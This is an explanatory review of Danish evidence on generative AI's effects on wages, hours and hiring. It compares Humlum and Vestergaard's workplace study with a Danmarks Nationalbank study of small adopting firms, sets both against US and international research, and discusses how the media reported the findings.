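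The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. His forecast therefore depends on AI speeding up AI research, and ordinary offices could see little change until late in the process.

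Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on explosive growth, is more cautious about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate that Patel (2026) hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

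Past forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

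This record is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the institute's late dates, but it doesn't show that forecasters underestimated AI's economic effects. As Todd also notes, most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even $100 billion in revenue is less than 0.1% of world output.

### Which assumptions the Danish study tests

The Danish evidence bears most directly on forecasters' usually unstated assumption that workers save a lot of time soon after they get access to AI. Chatbots had spread quickly by late 2024, but users were saving little time. This supports the J-curve's premise that access alone is not enough, but not its prediction that reorganising work will eventually bring gains.

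The study provides little evidence about the case for transformative growth, which depends on AI replacing workers altogether and speeding up its own improvement. Someone who expects automated research to speed up growth could therefore accept every Danish result. Of the eleven occupations studied, software developers are probably the closest to AI researchers, and they reported saving about 6% of their time with 2024 tools.

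Marketing professionals saved far more time than teachers, and this unevenness gives the bottleneck argument some support. If AI keeps speeding up some jobs and hardly changes others, the slow ones will increasingly limit total output. But we can infer little about which tasks will still need people in 2040 from what chatbots could not do for teachers in 2024.

A single measurement also can't show how fast the savings are growing. Starting from 3% in 2024, savings would reach 48% in 2032 if they doubled every two years, but in 2040 if they doubled every four. A second survey with the same questions would help distinguish these paths more than a more precise figure for 2024 would.

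## How was the study used in disputes over AI hype and job losses, and has later evidence borne it out?

Most commentators who cited the study in 2025 used it to argue that people had exaggerated AI's economic effects. The records show no effect on pay or hours up to 2024, but some commentators drew conclusions about AI companies' spending, or about future jobs, that the data cannot support. Later evidence supports the study's findings on wages and total employment in Denmark, but not on hiring. Small Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 have since hired fewer people than similar firms without it, although AI may not be the reason.

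### What commentators made of it

News of the paper spread in late April 2025. Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics blog, posted the abstract with the comment "Slow takeoff, people, slow takeoff." "Slow takeoff" is the view that AI will change the economy gradually rather than suddenly. Two years of flat pay are consistent with that view, but equally consistent with a sudden change in 2028.

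In *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*, an article for the technology site The Register, Claburn (2025) wrote that the finding "calls into question the huge capital expenditures" behind AI models, a remark that Slashdot readers debated. The Danish study doesn't support this conclusion, because the return on that spending depends on what customers will pay for AI, and an employer may pay for a tool that raises profits without changing wages.

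Some outlets misreported the study's findings. Rowe (2025), in *Study*, an article for Tech.co, reported that chatbots had raised pay by 3–7%. That figure is the estimated pass-through of time savings to pay, which implies a raise of 0.1–0.2%. The title of TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* contradicts the article's summary, which gives a time saving of 2.8%. TechRadar also reported that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, adding to their workloads. That figure counts workers rather than hours, so it doesn't establish whether the new work cancelled out the time saved.

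Other coverage was more careful. In a passage that FlowingData quoted, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica applied the 1% margin of error only to average effects, a limit that the paper's abstract blurs. The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* said that workers had estimated their own time savings, and that larger benefits might follow once companies had reorganised.

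Humlum's own statements were about the present. Humlum told Claburn that chatbots had spread remarkably fast but had "not moved the needle" on economic outcomes, and described a "middle phase" in which employers were still working out how to use the tools. Speaking to Fortune (2025), Humlum wondered whether people spent the time they saved on anything productive. None of these remarks rules out later effects, although the 2025 paper encouraged a stronger reading by challenging talk of an imminent transformation.

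In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected to that challenge, saying that hardly anyone expected so sudden a change, that the study "can only show past changes", and that existing tools could not yet replace workers one for one. Another replied that Silicon Valley was full of people who did expect it, and cited a memo in which Shopify's chief executive told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more staff. The first commenter was right about the study's limits, but weak tools cannot fully explain the flat pay, because pay was just as flat among people who reported the largest time savings.

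### Amodei's warning and the youngest workers

In May 2025, a few weeks after the paper appeared, Dario Amodei warned about the loss of entry-level white-collar jobs, which he said could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The Danish records end before that period began, so they cannot refute his forecast and can only show whether the losses had already started.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found signs that AI had reduced young workers' employment in some occupations in the United States. The three Stanford economists studied monthly payroll records for millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms, up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. In absolute terms, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%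 from late 2022, while older workers' employment in those occupations rose by 6–9%.

The 16% comes from comparing young people in different occupations at the same firm. This removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but not of a slump in exposed occupations everywhere. AI is a more plausible cause because the pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, and because entry-level jobs declined where people mainly use the chatbot Claude to automate tasks but not where they mainly use it as an aid. But they caution that other factors may have contributed, and they measured only what AI could do in each occupation, not which firms used it.

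Humlum and Vestergaard did know which employers encouraged chatbots, and the March 2026 version of their paper is partly a reply. Early-career jobs had also declined in Denmark in several of the eleven occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. Aarhus University has also published findings that youth employment in exposed Danish occupations fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, while total jobs did not fall and employment among workers over 50 rose.

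If chatbots were replacing young staff, we would expect the largest falls at workplaces that promoted them. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference, and their margin of error excludes an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so the most that adoption could explain is:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points, out of a decline of 0.6

That is at most a quarter of the decline, and the best estimate is close to zero. The calculation assumes that AI affects young people's jobs only through employers encouraging its use. Many people at the other workplaces used chatbots anyway, which would make the two groups look more alike. If every firm had frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, the fall would appear in the American comparison of occupations but not in the Danish comparison of workplaces. The two results are therefore compatible, but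 the Danish one makes it less likely that chatbots were already doing the missing workers' jobs.

Researchers also dispute when the decline began. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 paper by Morgan Frank and colleagues, *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*. If the deterioration began before November 2022, something else must have started it, though AI could have made it worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that exposure to AI did not meaningfully predict young people's employment in earlier years, even during the pandemic, and that the gap is clearest from late 2022 onwards. In *Generative AI*, published on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan (2026) found that new online vacancies had fallen more than twice as much in the most exposed roles as in the least exposed. Those figures cannot settle the dispute because they count from mid-2022, several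 months before ChatGPT was released.

Another objection to Amodei's forecast is that AI can do a central task without eliminating the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) gives the example of radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. Radiologists still have to check findings against a patient's history, judge how urgent they are and sign the report. But even when AI doesn't take over all of a job's work, an employer can leave a post vacant if the remaining staff become fast enough to share that work.

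### The Danish central bank's hiring study

Bonin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in September 2026. The three economists at Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, linked an official survey of firms' technology use to the same monthly pay records that Humlum and Vestergaard used. Statistics Denmark kept asking about AI in 2022, when the EU dropped the question, so the economists could identify firms that first reported using it in 2023. They compared these adopters with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported no AI use.

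Adopters were larger than non-adopters from the start and employed more people in exposed occupations, so Bonin and colleagues compared each firm with its own past. They extended its 2021–2022 employment trend and calculated how far the firm later departed from it. They then subtracted the non-adopters' departure from the adopters'. By this measure, adopters were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. A firm can fall below trend without shrinking. One that was on course to grow from 50 people to 56 but stayed at 50 would be 11% below.

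The entire gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, which were about 15% below trend by late 2025, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Firms hired less but did not lay off more people, and wages did not respond. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend, and the average age of the workforce rose. Employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the fall was steeper among young university graduates. Larger adopters also moved towards less exposed occupations without reducing total staff.

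Total employment in Denmark did not fall, because the AI adopters that fell behind employ too few people to affect it. Exposed industries did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of those losses to adoption. The rest arose because those industries have more firms that were shrinking anyway.

Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim. They think a single strategy probably determines both a firm's use of AI and its staffing. For example, an owner who wants to keep costs down might buy AI subscriptions and stop recruiting at the same time, much as Shopify's memo linked the two. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that AI was already doing the work of the people they didn't hire.

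Danmarks Nationalbank presented the results more boldly than the working paper does. The subtitle of its podcast episode *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) means "the transition has begun". Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, used similar words in Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), but added that people whom firms that adopted AI might have hired had apparently found jobs elsewhere. Myllerup's *Nationalbanken* (2026), in the business newspaper Børsen, reports that Krogstrup would not call the result a sign that AI had begun to take jobs in Denmark.

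### Why the two Danish studies differ

The bank's data run almost a year longer, but that cannot fully explain why the results differ, because they already differ two years after ChatGPT's launch.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | Workplace that encouraged chatbots, according to its workers in late 2024 | Firm that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces without encouragement | Firms in the same industry that reported no AI use |
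| Employment after two years | No change, with effects above 2% excluded | 6% below trend |
| Youngest workers | No extra decline at adopters | Steeper fall at adopters |
| Pay | No change | No change |

The definition of an adopter probably explains part of the difference. In 2023 only 15% of the firms in the bank's survey used AI, whereas 43% of Humlum and Vestergaard's workplaces encouraged chatbots a year later. Many of those workplaces may have begun only in 2024, too late for a change in hiring to show by December. If a third of those workplaces had adopted AI in 2023 and fallen 6% behind, while the rest had not changed, the average gap would be 2%, about the smallest gap Humlum and Vestergaard could detect.

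Averaging across firm sizes could hide an effect in the same way. Humlum and Vestergaard's average includes branches of large companies, where the bank also finds no fall in employment. But size may matter less than the bank's September paper suggests. In *Prompting Change*, a conference presentation from June, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found a similar decline when they gave more weight to firms with more employees, which should have made an effect confined to small firms much weaker.

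The two studies also cover different parts of the economy. Humlum and Vestergaard's eleven occupations include teachers, whose employers are often public and cannot easily change pay or staffing. The June version of the bank's study covered more than 4,000 firms. Of these, 54% exported, and 36% of their workers were women, compared with 35% and 50% for all Danish firms with at least ten employees. This suggests that the sample included few schools and other public services. If private firms adjust faster, the bank would be more likely to find an effect. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect in mostly private occupations such as software development and marketing, though their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

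The extended trend is the most worrying part of the bank's method. Denmark was recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and 2022, and a small firm that grew quickly in those years would probably have slowed down with or without AI. If the recovery exaggerated adopters' trends by 3.5 percentage points a year more than non-adopters', the gap would be 7% after two years and about 10% by late 2025, even if AI had no effect. These figures are close to what the bank found. Firms that hired too many programmers during the boom would also later recruit fewer young graduates in exposed occupations.

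Bonin and colleagues show that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because they fitted each firm's trend to those same two years, which made large departures unlikely. Their comparison within detailed industries is more helpful, since it removes any slowdown that affected a whole industry. In June, they also gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters in size, hours and pay before 2023, which increased the estimated fall over two years from about 8% to about 14%. The decline therefore remains when the firms compared are more alike, but its magnitude depends a lot on the method, and similar firms may still have diverged for reasons other than adoption.

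Both teams work with Statistics Denmark's records, so they could test most of these explanations directly. Humlum and Vestergaard could repeat their workplace comparison for small private firms that used AI in 2023, and the bank could try trends from other years. For now, the bank's result is good evidence that small early adopters hired less than expected from their past growth, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

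### Evidence from other countries

Surveys in the euro area, which does not include Denmark, suggest the opposite. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found that firms investing in AI were nearly 2% more likely to take on additional staff than firms that were not. Small firms accounted for the effect, and AI made no difference to employment at large ones. The growth came from firms that used AI for research and innovation. Firms that invest in a new technology are often expanding already, so this result, like the Danish one, does not establish that AI caused the change in employment.

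Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, tried to get around that problem. They analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and treated a company as an AI adopter if its advertisements involved the use of generative AI. They then examined adopters' foreign affiliates. A parent company's decision to adopt AI may well spread to these affiliates, but it is less likely to depend on how many workers they need. Comparing them with similar affiliates elsewhere therefore gives a better indication of AI's own effect.

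At the affiliates of adopting companies, the junior share of the workforce fell mainly because senior employment grew. Total employment may have risen slightly. If a firm with 20 juniors among 100 employees hires ten more seniors, its junior share drops from 20% to 18% although no junior has lost a job. The same effect could explain some of the Danish decline in early-career employment, which Humlum and Vestergaard also measure as a share, but not the 6% absolute fall that Chandar and the other Stanford economists found among young Americans in the most exposed occupations.

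We can also learn little from affiliates of multinational companies about small independent firms, where the Danish central bank found its entire effect. Because Chandar and Klein Teeselink identify adopters from job advertisements, they may miss companies that use AI and have stopped recruiting.
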